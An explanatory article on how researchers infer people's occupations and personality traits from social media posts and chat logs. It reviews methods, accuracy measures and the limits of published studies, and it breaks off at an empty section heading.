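# Inferring users' occupations and personality traits from chat logs

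## What is inferred, from what text, and how accuracy is measured

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person, such as their job or temperament, from text in which they have not stated it. Computer scientists usually call the field author profiling and have worked on it since at least the 2000s. For most of that time they used trained classifiers, which are models fitted to texts by people whose attributes the researchers already knew. A trained classifier assigns each new author a label or score from a fixed set. A general language model needs no such fitting. Someone can give it the text and ask in plain words what the author does for a living. Researchers call this zero-shot inference, and a model used this way is a prompted model. Assistants such as ChatGPT run on such models and hold long records of what their users have typed.

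Here is an invented message to an assistant: "Can you make this email less snippy? I've got 31 lab reports to get through by Monday, two of them are word for word identical, and I'm seeing one set of parents on Thursday. This is my fourth draft and I still feel sick about sending it."

The writer doesn't name a job, but a school science teacher is an easy guess. University instructors also mark lab reports, but they seldom meet parents, and a private tutor would not have 31 pupils handing in work at once. The writer probably teaches at a secondary school, since small children don't write lab reports.

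Personality is harder to infer than occupation. Four drafts might point to conscientiousness, the sick feeling to neuroticism, and the wish to sound less snippy to agreeableness. But a teacher who is usually calm and fairly careless could write the same thing on one bad Sunday. The pile of lab reports suggests a teacher because few other people would have one, but nearly everyone has dreaded sending an email. To infer a trait from that dread, a reader would want to know how other people write in the same situation and how this person writes during the rest of the year.

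Self-disclosure is a user's explicit statement of a fact about themselves, such as "I teach chemistry", which leaves nothing to infer about their occupation. Inference relies on indirect evidence. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a comment about getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". The commenter mentions no city, but the manoeuvre is particular to Melbourne, and GPT-4 inferred the location from it. A long chat log mixes disclosure with indirect evidence, and once a user has mentioned her job, every later guess about it is trivial. A study that scores a model on the whole log therefore needs to report whether the log included such statements.

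The amount of text also varies widely between studies. *An analysis of the user occupational class through Twitter content* (Preoţiuc-Pietro, Lampos and Aletras, 2015) used about 2,000 tweets for each of its 5,191 users. Staab and colleagues had about eleven Reddit comments per profile. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) used single conversations in which each person took fifteen turns with a chatbot. Months of real use can produce thousands of messages, but many are hard to interpret as evidence about the user, such as a recipe request, a pasted error message, or a cover letter for a cousin.

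### The Big Five and how a questionnaire scores them

Most of the personality research uses the Big Five, five scales on which psychologists describe how people differ. The standard modern questionnaire is the BFI-2, which Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, built with three narrower "facets" inside each scale:

| Scale | Name in the BFI-2 | Facets |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Open-Mindedness | intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity, creative imagination |
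| Conscientiousness | Conscientiousness | organization, productiveness, responsibility |
| Extraversion | Extraversion | sociability, assertiveness, energy level |
| Agreeableness | Agreeableness | compassion, respectfulness, trust |
| Neuroticism | Negative Emotionality | anxiety, depression, emotional volatility |

Soto and John renamed neuroticism because "neurotic" sounds like a diagnosis in everyday English. Other researchers reverse the scale and call it emotional stability.

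The BFI-2 consists of 60 short phrases that complete the sentence "I am someone who...", and respondents rate each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Twelve phrases measure each trait. For conscientiousness, six describe the high end ("Is dependable, steady") and six the low end ("Tends to be disorganized"). The scorer reverses the answers to the low-end phrases, so that a 5 becomes a 1 and a 4 becomes a 2, and averages all twelve. The even split is meant to offset some people's tendency to agree with any statement. Someone who answers 4 to everything gets six 4s and six 2s, which average to 3, the midpoint.

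The questionnaire gives each person a score on a scale, which is meaningful only in comparison with other people's scores. In Soto and John's internet sample of 1,000 people, the average conscientiousness score was 3.43, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so a score of 3.4 is about average. The questionnaire doesn't define a score at which someone becomes "an extravert". Researchers who want a yes-or-no label have to choose a cutoff, often at the middle of the scale, and people just either side of it get opposite labels despite nearly identical scores.

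### Nine jobs or several hundred

Jobs come in categories, but the number of categories depends on the classification. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the British government's statistics agency, groups jobs by skill level, meaning roughly how long it takes to become competent, and specialisation, meaning the field of knowledge involved. The groups nest, and each level adds a digit to the code. In the 2010 edition of its classification, chief executives have the code 1115, within minor group 111 (chief executives and senior officials), sub-major group 11 (corporate managers and directors) and major group 1 (managers, directors and senior officials).

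Other occupational schemes have the same structure but different numbers of groups. The United States uses the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification*, last revised in 2018. The International Labour Organization's scheme is ISCO-08. Aristotle Metadata, a registry of data standards, lists the number of groups at each level of ISCO-08.

| Scheme | Broadest level | Second level | Third level | Fourth level |
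|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2010 edition | 9 | 25 | 90 | 369 |
| UK, 2020 edition | 9 | 26 | 104 | 412 |
| US, 2018 edition | 23 | 98 | 459 | 867 |
| International, ISCO-08 | 10 | 43 | 130 | 436 |

According to ONS's *Overview of the extended Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) 2020*, many users of the scheme asked for more detail, and the agency split the 412 British occupational groups into 1,384.

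What it means for a model to predict occupation depends on the categories used. The nine-class British scheme puts both a science teacher and a mechanical engineer under professional occupations, so a classifier that mistook the teacher for an engineer would be correct at that level but wrong at the next, more detailed one. The categories also change between editions. For the 2020 edition, ONS moved some jobs from "associate professional" to "professional" because more of them now need a degree. A classifier trained on the 2010 labels would score lower on those jobs under the new edition, even if its predictions stayed the same. ONS scheduled another revision to run from autumn 2026 to spring 2029.

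### What counts as the right answer

Researchers score predictions against a "ground truth", which is less certain than the term suggests. It is a questionnaire result, something people have said about themselves, or someone else's opinion, and the choice among these affects how difficult the task appears.

Peters and colleagues had 566 American participants chat with a bot and then fill in the BFI-2, a personality questionnaire. Such scores record how people see themselves, including much that they would never show in writing, so inferring them from text looks hard. In *The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment*, Koutsoumpis and colleagues (2022) pooled 31 samples, with 85,724 people in all, to measure how well 52 categories of words (negative emotion words, for example) track the Big Five. The word categories explained 5.1% of the variation in people's ratings of themselves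 and 38.5% of the variation in observers' ratings.

Part of that gap may be real, since other people know us largely by what we say and do. But an observer who judges the author from the same text has used the same clues as the model. A high score then shows that the model's judgments match a human reader's, and both can be wrong about the author.

The ground truth for occupation is usually self-reported. Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues searched Twitter profile descriptions for the job titles in the British scheme, checked the matches by hand, and removed about half, including company accounts and people whose description did not show that they held the job. They also withheld the descriptions from the classifier, because these contained the answer. The sample still covers only people who state their job in their profile, and only 20% of the 500 random profiles they checked contained anything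 about a job. People who state their job may well tweet about work more than others do, in which case the classifier's measured accuracy is higher than it would be for all users. Profiles can also be jokes or out of date, which lowers measured accuracy when a correct guess is counted as wrong.

When annotators supply the labels, the ground truth is a reader's judgement. Staab and colleagues read 520 Reddit profiles and recorded whatever they could establish about each user, with certainty and hardness scores from 1 to 5. They could use a search engine for the hard cases and could see which forum each comment came from, which the models could not see. They then dropped the labels they were unsure of, which reduced the total from 1,184 to 1,066.

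This is a sensible way to get labels for people nobody can interview, but it makes the task look easy, because an attribute gets into the test only if a human could find it in the text. The 520 profiles yielded 79 occupation labels, so the occupation score doesn't cover the large majority of authors, whose occupations the annotators couldn't label from their comments. Of those 79 labels, 45 had the lowest hardness score, at which the text tends to state the attribute outright, so a good part of the occupation test involves reading the answer rather than inferring it.

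### Scoring a trait

For scores on a scale, researchers mostly report the correlation, r. They convert each person's predicted and true scores to standard deviations from the group's average, multiply the two, and average the products over everyone. The result is 1 if the predictions and true scores have a perfect positive linear relation, 0 if they have no linear relation, and negative if higher predictions tend to go with lower true scores. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in true scores that the predictions account for, which is only 16% at r = .40 and 1.4% at r = .12.

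Correlation measures how well a model ranks people relative to one another, not whether its scores are too high or too low overall. In the study by Peters and colleagues, GPT-4 rated people lower than they rated themselves on all five traits, by about 0.4 points for openness and 1.6 points for neuroticism on the five-point scale. A uniform shift like that does not change the correlation, but it would seriously mislead anyone who took an individual's score at face value.

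Small samples also make accuracy estimates imprecise. With 95 people, an observed r of .12 has a 95% confidence interval from about -.08 to .31, so the true correlation could be zero or moderate. With 1,000 people, the interval is about .06 to .18.

Then there is the questionnaire's own noise. Suppose that every measured score is a true score plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from true scores. Random error on one measure has nothing to do with the other measure, so it adds nothing to how the two vary together, but it does spread the scores out, and the correlation shrinks:

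observed r = true r × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Soto and John report two kinds of reliability for the BFI-2. Internal consistency, or how strongly the twelve items of a scale correlate with one another, ranges from .83 to .90. Retest reliability, based on 110 students who took the questionnaire again eight weeks later, ranges from .76 to .84, with an average of .80. At a reliability of .80, a perfect model with no noise of its own would correlate with the questionnaire scores at √.80, or about .89. A true correlation of .45 would be measured as .40.

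Models' ratings are also noisy, which is a reason to average three ratings of each conversation, as Peters and colleagues did. Shorter questionnaires further lower the maximum accuracy that can be measured. The BFI-2 comes in 30-item and 15-item versions, but *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)*, the Colby College page where Soto distributes the test, recommends the full version for most studies because it is more reliable and valid.

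The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated, which isn't always true. In the study by Peters and colleagues, participants filled in the questionnaire right after the chat, so a bad mood that day could affect both and raise the correlation.

A questionnaire's imperfect reliability limits how well a model's predictions can correlate with its scores, but this limit explains little of a weak result. Correcting an observed r of .12 for a reliability of .80 raises it only to .13, so when a model does badly against a questionnaire, most of the shortfall must come from something else, such as the text or the model.

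Inferred personality scores are better judged against how well people agree than against a perfect match. Soto and John compared 184 students' self-ratings with ratings by someone who knew them well, usually a friend or romantic partner, on the same 60 items. The two sets of scores correlated at .56 on average, from .42 for openness to .69 for extraversion. Even when the same people filled in two questionnaires about a week apart, their scores on the BFI-2 and the NEO PI-R, an older and much longer Big Five test, correlated at only .72 on average.

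If we assume that predicted and true scores are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of the two), we can convert r into the share of a model's "high" ratings that are correct. Suppose the model rates people as high on a trait when their predicted score is in the top third, which starts 0.43 standard deviations above the average. At r = .30, about 15.2% of all people are above that line on both the predicted and the true score. Since the model rates a third of all people as high, about 46% of those ratings are right. The same calculation gives the other rows, and the share of people rated high who are really in the bottom third.

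| Correlation | Really in the top third | Really in the bottom third |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| .12 | 38% | 29% |
| .30 | 46% | 22% |
| .40 | 50% | 18% |
| .56 (a friend or partner) | 58% | 12% |

At r = .12, the model classifies five more people in every hundred correctly than random guessing would. That makes it nearly useless for judging one user, but an advertiser who wants to reach a million people who lean slightly towards anxiety might still pay for it.

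### Scoring a job

For categories, the obvious measure is accuracy, the share of people whose label the model gets right. Accuracy means little without a baseline, the score possible without reading the text. In the data of Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues, 34.4% of the users are in the professional class, so a program that always answers "professional" would reach that accuracy, and their best classifier's 52.7% should be compared with it. The baseline drops quickly as the classes get finer. When the same users are divided into 55 minor groups, the largest holds only 3.5% of them, so 30% accuracy there would be a bigger achievement than 40% among nine classes.

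Some studies allow several guesses. Top-1 accuracy counts only the model's first answer, while top-3 accuracy counts a success if any of its first three answers is right. On the Reddit profiles, GPT-4 had a top-1 accuracy of 85.5% and a top-3 accuracy of 95.2% across all eight attributes that Staab and colleagues tested. High top-3 accuracy is easier to reach when there are few options. On the nine-class Twitter data, a program that ignored the text and always named the three most common classes would have a top-3 accuracy of about 72%.

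Accuracy also hides what happens to rare jobs. For a single job, recall is the share of the people who hold it that the model finds, and precision is the share of the people it flags who really hold it. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Researchers often compute F1 for each class and take the plain average, called macro F1, so that rare classes count as much as common ones. A program that always answers "professional" gets a macro F1 of about .06 on the Twitter data, which is a fairer measure of its performance than its 34% accuracy.

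When a job is rare, a detector can also be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose that 1 user in 200 holds a given job, and that a detector catches 80% of those users and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. Among 10,000 users, 50 hold the job, and the detector flags 40 of them. It also flags 199 of the other 9,950. Of the 239 people it flags, 40 hold the job, or about 17%.

Recall is 80%, precision 17% and F1 about .28. Overall accuracy is 97.9%, but a program that never flags anybody would be right 99.5% of the time, because only 0.5% of users have the job. On a balanced sample, half of it people with the job and half without, the same error rates would give a precision of 98%. To raise precision to about two thirds among real users, the rate of false flags would have to fall from 2% to 0.2%.

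## Trained models that predict personality from writing

The simplest way to look for personality in text is to count words. In 1999 the psychologists James Pennebaker and Laura King compared students' personal essays with their Big Five scores. Students high in neuroticism wrote "I" and "me" more often, and extraverts used more words for positive emotions. *You are what you tweet* (Qiu, Lin and colleagues, 2012) lists about thirty such correlations from that study. They were modest, but later studies have found many of them again.

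Most researchers do this counting with a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, or LIWC. Its English dictionary holds about 4,500 words and word stems, sorted into categories such as family or negative emotion. As Biel, Tsiminaki and colleagues (2013) explain in *Hi YouTube!*, LIWC looks up every word of a text, adds one to each category the word belongs to, and divides the totals by the number of words in the text. In the previous section's invented message about lab reports, four of the 47 words ("I've", "I'm", "my" and "I"), or 8.5%, are first person singular. A family category would also count "parents", although the message refers to other people's parents. Mistakes like that matter a lot in one message but may matter less over thousands of words.

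### Building a model from Facebook posts

To score people's personalities from a list of correlations, researchers have to combine the counts into one prediction per trait and check it on new people. *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (Park, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) did this with far more people than earlier studies had used.

Park and colleagues needed text and questionnaire scores from the same people, which are hard to get in bulk. They got both from myPersonality, a Facebook application that offered users a personality test and let them share the results with friends. About 4.5 million people installed it between 2007 and 2012. The researchers kept 71,556 users who had given it access to their status messages, had written at least 1,000 words in them, and were under 65. These users had written an average of 4,107 words, their median age was 20, and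 63% were women.

The next job was to turn the posts into numbers. LIWC's categories come from psychologists' ideas about which words belong together, and words outside the dictionary count for nothing. Park and colleagues took their vocabulary from the posts themselves. Their software split the posts into words, treated emoticons, "!!!" and "omg" as words too, and added two- and three-word phrases that people write much more often than chance would predict. The test for a phrase was its pointwise mutual information:

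PMI = log( p(phrase) / product of p(each word) )

If "happy" were one word in 1,000 and "birthday" one in 2,000, they would appear side by side by chance about once in two million words. People write "happy birthday" far more often than that, so it counts as a phrase. The researchers then dropped words and phrases used by fewer than 1% of users, which left 24,530. For each user, they recorded how often each one occurred relative to the user's total words, and whether it occurred at all.

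They also had the computer find 2,000 topics, meaning groups of words that tend to turn up in the same messages. This step used no information about who wrote what. One topic included "human", "spiritual", "compassion", "existence" and "universe". A user's score on a topic is:

p(topic, user) = sum over all words of p(topic | word) × p(word | user)

So somebody who often writes "spiritual" scores high on that topic even if she never writes "universe".

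That made 51,060 numbers per person, many of them useless or nearly duplicates. For each trait, Park and colleagues threw out the features with little or no correlation with the questionnaire score and merged those that rise and fall together, which left 5,106. They then fitted a ridge regression. The predicted score is a weighted sum of the features, and the computer picks the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

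sum of (true score − predicted score)² + λ × sum of (weight)²

If training minimized only the squared errors, the weights would also fit chance patterns in the training sample. The penalty on large weights, whose strength λ the researchers choose, limits how much the prediction can depend on a word that a few anxious people happened to use often.

Park and colleagues fitted the model to 66,732 people and tested it on 4,824 others. The separate test group matters because a model can seem to predict personality in the people it was fitted to even when it has learned nothing useful. If an ordinary regression is fitted to 250 people using 50 word counts unrelated to personality, it will on average still "explain" 50/249, or 20%, of the variation in their scores, which is a correlation of about .45. The same model would be worthless on new people. *Digital Phenotyping of Big Five Personality Traits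 via Facebook Data Mining* (Marengo and Montag, 2020) lists a study of 250 Facebook users that reported correlations of .59 to .71 without such a test. Each person's messages also have to be kept together in either the training or the test group, or a model can do well by recognising authors from the training data.

For the held-out users, Park and colleagues' predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at .43 for openness, .42 for extraversion, .37 for conscientiousness, and .35 for both agreeableness and neuroticism. The average correlation was .38 overall, .41 among users who had taken a 100-item questionnaire, and .34 among those who had taken a 20-item one, probably because the shorter test is less reliable.

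The larger vocabulary improves the predictions. In 2013 Schwartz and colleagues, whose team overlapped with Park's, predicted the traits of about 75,000 Facebook users. Park and colleagues report that words, phrases and topics gave correlations of .31 to .41 in that study, while word categories gave .21 to .29.

These features mostly ignore context, so "sick" counts the same in "sick of this job" and "sick guitar solo". Many newer classifiers use a transformer such as RoBERTa, a neural network that its developers first train to guess hidden words in a huge amount of ordinary text. The network learns to represent each word by a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. Researchers then fine-tune the network on writing by people whose personality labels they know, adjusting it until its output matches the labels. They don't have to choose features, but they can no longer look up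 the weight for a word like "party". *Text speaks louder*, a comparison of fine-tuned models on Big Five and Myers-Briggs data, uses a technique called integrated gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to a prediction.

### Which words go with which trait

*The kernel of truth in text-based personality assessment* (Koutsoumpis et al.) pooled the correlations between LIWC categories and people's ratings of their own personality. The table gives some of the strongest correlations, corrected for the unreliability of the questionnaires.

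| Trait | High scorers use more | High scorers use fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | words over six letters (.11), articles (.09) | family words (-.08), words about home (-.08) |
| Conscientiousness | work words (.08), time words (.07) | negative emotion words (-.12), swear words (-.11) |
| Extraversion | social words (.08), words about friends (.07) | tentative words (-.07), negations (-.05) |
| Agreeableness | positive emotion words (.10), social words (.08) | anger words (-.14), swear words (-.10) |
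| Neuroticism | negative emotion words (.12), "I" words (.10) | articles (-.05), "we" words (-.05) |

None of these is much use by itself. Even the link between anger words and low agreeableness accounts for only 2% of the variation.

Facebook users whom Park and colleagues' model rated as extraverted tended to write "party", "stoked" and "pumped", while those it rated as introverted tended to write "computer", "chemistry", "probably" and "apparently". Both "depression" and "fucking" were associated with neuroticism. People write "depression" much less often than "fucking", so a model needs a very large sample to learn how strongly it predicts neuroticism.

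Some words affect the predicted scores for several traits at once. "Great" and "wonderful" go with high predicted scores for both agreeableness and conscientiousness, and "damn" and "bullshit" go with low ones, so the two predictions correlate at .44. People's questionnaire scores on those traits correlate at only .17. The five predicted scores therefore contain less separate information than five questionnaire scores, and they may partly measure how cheerful and polite someone is in public.

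Users who rated themselves as more conscientious reported slightly fewer recent visits to a physician (r = -.05), but users whose language the model rated as more conscientious reported more (r = .12). Age is one possible explanation, since older users may both swear less and see doctors more. If so, the model's conscientiousness scores partly reflected age.

The predictions did better in other comparisons. Predicted extraversion correlated with the number of Facebook friends at .23, compared with .18 for the questionnaire. Predicted openness correlated with liberal politics at .22, which is weaker than the questionnaire's .32 but unlikely to be due to chance.

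### What the reviews found

In reviews of many studies, typical accuracy is somewhat below that of the best Facebook models. *Predicting the Big 5 personality traits from digital footprints on social media* (Azucar, Marengo and Settanni, 2018) found average correlations from .29 for agreeableness to .40 for extraversion. These figures are too high for text alone, because the review covered all kinds of social media traces, including images, and accuracy was higher in studies that combined several kinds. *Can personality traits be measured by analyzing written language?* (Moreno, Martínez-Huertas and colleagues, 2021) combined 23 estimates from written language only and found average correlations from .26 for agreeableness and neuroticism to .30 for openness.

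Marengo and Montag found an average correlation of .34 for Facebook data. *Digital data and personality* (2024), a larger review in *Psychological Bulletin*, reported .30 across 42 studies of computer prediction.

These reviews share a lot of data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Marengo and Montag included 23 studies, 17 of which used myPersonality. Still, a correlation of about .3 is a fair summary of the results for text. Marengo and Montag concluded that such predictions may be useful for groups but not for assessing individuals.

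Studies conflict on whether people do better. *Digital data and personality* also pooled studies of human judges, whose ratings correlated with self-ratings at .38 for neuroticism and up to .57 for openness, which puts people ahead of computers. Park and colleagues found that their model did slightly better than people among 745 users whose friends had rated them. The model's ratings correlated with the users' self-ratings at .39 on average, and the friends' ratings at .32. But the friends had answered only two questions per trait, and in other studies people who know someone well often reach .40 to .60.

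Averaging the model's prediction with the friend's rating gave .45, so the posts contained something that the friends' answers had missed.

### Why observers' impressions look easier to predict

The word categories in Koutsoumpis and colleagues' review explained far more of the variation in observers' personality ratings (38.5%) than in self-ratings (5.1%). Whether this means that writing reveals the personality other people see, and that self-ratings are the problem, depends on who the observers were and what they had seen.

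There were only 1,637 people in the observer samples, against roughly 84,000 in the self-rating samples, and nearly all of the 1,637 came from four studies:

- Qiu and colleagues had eight undergraduates read a month of tweets from each of 142 Twitter users, without pictures or profile details.
- Biel and colleagues used ratings of 442 YouTube vloggers by people who had watched one minute of each video, so the raters had also seen a face and heard a voice.
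- A 2006 study by Mehl and colleagues had six judges listen to snippets of sound from recorders that 96 people wore for two days.
- Sandy (2013), in *Predicting accuracy in first impressions based on language use in computer-mediated communication*, studied online first impressions and supplied 942 people, more than half of the total, with one rater each.

These observers formed first impressions, largely from the same language that LIWC counted. People rate themselves based on decades of experience, most of which never appears in their tweets.

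Psychologists use "cue validity" for how strongly a cue, such as swearing, correlates with a trait, and "cue utilization" for how strongly it correlates with a judge's impression of that trait. In Koutsoumpis and colleagues' data, swearing correlated at -.10 with self-rated agreeableness and at -.39 with observers' ratings of it, so observers treated swearing as a much stronger sign of disagreeableness than the self-ratings justify. Similarly, word count correlated at .31 with observers' ratings of extraversion but only .03 with self-ratings.

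In Sandy's study, a single observer's scores correlated with self-ratings at .03 to .13, which is close to zero. The average of Mehl's six judges did better, at .21 to .41. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the ratings of eight readers, the result was accurate for agreeableness and neuroticism but not for the other three traits. A single reader was not significantly accurate for any trait.

The 38.5% is also only a rough estimate. It includes a correction for unreliable ratings, without which the observer figure is 24.2% and the self-rating figure is 3.8%. It also leaves out LIWC's broadest categories. When Koutsoumpis and colleagues added these few categories, which overlap with the others, the corrected observer figure rose to 48%, while the self-rating figure rose only from 5.1% to 5.3%. The gap between the two is still too large to be due to chance, since fifty meaningless word counts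 would explain only about 3% of the variation in a single sample of 1,637 people.

So strangers readily form opinions of a person from text, but those opinions often disagree with the person's own account. A model trained on strangers' ratings would get much better scores than one trained on questionnaires, and would reproduce the strangers' prejudice about swearing. Writing can also reveal more than the 5.1% figure suggests. That figure corresponds to a correlation of about .23, roughly what Schwartz and colleagues got from word categories, while the .38 from the larger Facebook vocabulary corresponds to 14%.

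### Accuracies above 80%

Some papers report results that look far better than these. Shahnazari and Ayyoubzadeh (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa on Telegram messages and reported 86% accuracy in *Who Are You Behind the Screen?* They cite another team that reached 88.6% on a data set from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. Both teams predicted Myers-Briggs types, which place people on one side or the other of four divisions, such as introvert or extravert, giving sixteen types.

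Part of the difference is just the unit. Suppose we cut a trait at its average, so that half of all people count as high and half as low, and ask how often the prediction lands on the correct side. For normally distributed scores:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

At r = .38 this gives 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The percentage sounds better than the correlation, although both describe the same model. To reach 86% on such a split just by predicting personality better, a model would need a correlation of about .9, which is as high as a perfect model could get against a questionnaire with a reliability of .80. Most of the gap between 62% and 86% must therefore come from something else.

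The Kaggle data come from PersonalityCafe, a forum about personality types where members mention their own type and compare notes with others who share it. A classifier trained on these posts can predict a member's type from mentions of its name or from the discussion around it, which is closer to reading self-disclosure than to inferring a trait. It will be much less useful for people who have never heard of Myers-Briggs.

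Uneven class sizes also inflate accuracy because they raise the baseline. Shahnazari and Ayyoubzadeh note that some personality types are much more common than others in Reddit data.

They reached their own 86% by using the model's confidence to choose which people it judged, so it did not cover everyone. This can raise accuracy without improving the model. For example, a model with r = .38 that judges only the 10% of people with the most extreme predictions, 5% at each end, will be right about 80% of the time. If it judges only the most extreme 2%, accuracy rises to about 86%, but it gives no answer for the other 98%, most of whom have fairly average personalities.

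Researchers can get a similar boost by leaving people with middling questionnaire scores out of the test. At r = .40, half of the people a model places in the top third belong there, 18% belong in the bottom third, and the rest belong in the middle. Leaving out the middle group raises the apparent accuracy of those ratings from 50% to 74% (50 out of 68). A company that wants to profile all of its users can't leave that group out, so it wouldn't get this boost.

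The labels are another reason for doubt. Shahnazari and Ayyoubzadeh cite a team that re-examined self-reported Myers-Briggs labels and judged about 30% of them wrong. If labels in other collections are that bad, a model that identified everyone's real type would match only about 70% of them. A model that matches 88% has probably learned how people talk when they call themselves an INTJ rather than how to identify their real type.

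### Other platforms, periods and languages

Park and colleagues tested their model on new people, but only on the same kind of text, from the same platform and the same years. They warned that it might not work on Twitter or even on other kinds of Facebook text, and wanted further validation before anyone used it there.

Koutsoumpis and colleagues compared samples and found that the links between words and traits changed with the setting. Self-rated extraversion correlated with the number of words people produced in speech (.23) but hardly at all in writing (.03). The correlation between anger words and conscientiousness was -.15 in informal language and -.05 in more formal language. Swearing was associated with openness among students, but not in the general population. A model keeps the weights it learned in training, so one trained on informal language would give anger words too much weight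 in a more formal setting.

Koutsoumpis and colleagues ran LIWC on their own manuscript for fun and found that a third of its words had more than six letters, a sign of high openness according to their results. Almost any article in *Psychological Bulletin* would get the same result, because psychologists use long technical terms such as "conscientiousness", so the result is weak evidence that the six authors are unusually open. To compare people on their use of long words, researchers need to compare texts of the same kind.

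Park and colleagues scored the same users in successive half-years, using at least 1,000 words from each, and the two sets of predictions correlated at .70 on average. This fell to .61 when at least a year separated the samples. The model is therefore fairly consistent about a person, but this doesn't show that its predictions are accurate. All of the posts also date from 2009 to 2011, and people's slang and the topics they write about have changed since then. Fixed dictionaries may also become outdated. The negative link between openness and words about home was -.16 in studies that used the 2001 version of LIWC and -.03 in those that used the 2015 version. Both the dictionary and the samples had changed, so it isn't clear which was responsible.

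These results offer little guidance for other languages, since Koutsoumpis and colleagues' review covers only English word categories. An English vocabulary can't score German text, and the correlations would not carry over to a translated dictionary. Researchers have to collect texts and questionnaires in the new language and fit a new model.

The same applies to conversations with an assistant. People post status messages to tell their friends news, but most of what they type to an assistant is requests for help, often with text somebody else wrote. Researchers who wanted a classifier for ChatGPT logs therefore trained it on donated chat histories, which came from far fewer people than the earlier Facebook data.

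## Trained models that predict occupation from writing

People write about their work, which gives occupation classifiers an advantage over personality classifiers. A nurse, for example, probably mentions patients more often than a plumber does. To test how well tweets predict occupation, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues downloaded up to 3,200 recent tweets from each of 5,191 Twitter users whose profiles named a job, 10.8 million tweets in all.

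### From tweets to a job class

The researchers first grouped words by meaning. They trained word2vec, a program that represents each word by a list of numbers, on a separate sample of tweets from early 2011. Words that people use in similar contexts, such as "diagnosis" and "symptoms", get similar numbers. The researchers then sorted 71,555 common words into 200 clusters of similar words, and described each user by how much they used words from each cluster.

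Their best classifier was a Gaussian process, which assumes that users with similar word use probably have similar jobs. It measures the similarity of two users like this:

similarity = σ² × exp( − sum over clusters of (difference in use)² / (2 × lengthscale²) )

Here σ² only sets the overall scale. Training sets a separate lengthscale for each cluster. If a cluster's lengthscale is short, even a small difference in how much two people use that cluster makes them count as dissimilar, so short lengthscales show which topics matter. The researchers trained one classifier for each of the nine British job classes to distinguish its members from everyone else, then assigned each user to the class with the highest probability.

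| What the Gaussian process used | Accuracy over nine classes |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always guess "professional") | 34.4% |
| 18 measures of popularity and posting habits | 34.2% |
| 30 word clusters | 47.1% |
| 200 word clusters | 52.7% |

Accuracy fell only from 33.9% to 29.2% when the number of occupation groups rose from 22 to 55. Always guessing the largest group would be right 15.6% of the time with 22 groups and 3.4% with 55.

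The 18 measures included the number of followers, tweets per day, and the share of tweets with links or hashtags. They did not help predict occupation, probably because popularity and posting habits differ little between job classes.

Knowing who a user's followers are helps much more, since people tend to connect with others in similar work. *Predicting Twitter User Socioeconomic Attributes with Network and Language Information* (2018) reports 50.4% accuracy for occupational class from users' connections alone, and a better result when the model also used topics. A survey, *The Homophily Principle in Social Network Analysis* (2020), describes a model that reached 61% partly by using the profile descriptions of users' followers and the people they follow. Chat logs have no follower data, so a model has to rely on the text.

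### Which topics gave people away

Averaged over the nine classifiers, the most useful word cluster was about art and design, followed by health, beauty care, higher education and software engineering. The table shows how many words per thousand came from some of the clusters for users at each end of the British scheme.

| Topic | Managers and professionals | Care, sales, machine and elementary jobs |
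|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 6.31 | 2.54 |
| Higher education | 6.04 | 2.56 |
| Corporate business | 5.15 | 1.41 |
| Politics | 2.14 | 1.06 |
| Football | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Beauty care | 1.40 | 2.24 |
| Stretched words ("yaaayy", "woooo") | 1.90 | 3.78 |

Some of these topics are about work, but words like "woooo" have little to do with most jobs, so the classifier probably picked up education, age and social background as well as occupation.

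The model mostly confused neighbouring classes. For example, it often classified administrative staff as professionals or associate professionals. The British scheme separates accountants from assistant accountants by skill level, although they may well tweet about the same things.

The 52.7% applies to an unusual group of people. Besides requiring a job in the profile, Preoţiuc-Pietro and colleagues took at most 200 accounts per job title, removed users who fitted more than one category, and dropped every minor group with fewer than 45 accounts. That left 55 of the 90 minor groups, with sales and customer service making up only 1.4% of the sample. Users who name a job in their profile may also tweet about work more than most people do, which would make their occupations easier to predict.

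### Bloggers' industries

Blogger, Google's blogging site, let users choose their industry from a menu. In *Predicting the Industry of Users on Social Media*, Pappas and Mihalcea (2016) used these choices as labels for 22,880 American bloggers. They merged similar industries, such as banking and investment banking, and dropped vague options such as "education", which left 14 industries.

They ranked words by how strongly each one pointed to some industry:

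score(word) = highest value, over all industries, of p(word | industry) / p(word)

If "pastor" were one word in 1,000 on religious blogs and one in 8,000 overall, it would be eight times as common on religious blogs and would score at least 8. A simple classifier that used the highest-scoring 90% of words predicted occupation correctly for 53.4% of bloggers, against a baseline of 18.9%. Leaving out the bottom 10% hardly changed its accuracy, so including most ordinary words did little harm.

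Adding other parts of the profile raised accuracy to 64.3%. Most of the improvement came from a free-text field where bloggers could state their occupation, so it largely reflects self-disclosure rather than inference. On the bloggers that Pappas and Mihalcea used to tune the system, the words in this field alone gave 56.6% accuracy, more than all the posts did, even though 29% of these bloggers had left it blank and others had written things like "momma".

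The full system identified more than 80% of the people in religion and real estate, but fewer than 17% of those in banking. It scattered the remaining bankers across the other industries. The top words for religion were "ministry", "jesus" and "pastor". For banking they were "secret", "agent" and "bank". Only "bank" has much to do with banking, which suggests that bankers blog about a wide range of topics.

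### Why topic matters more than style

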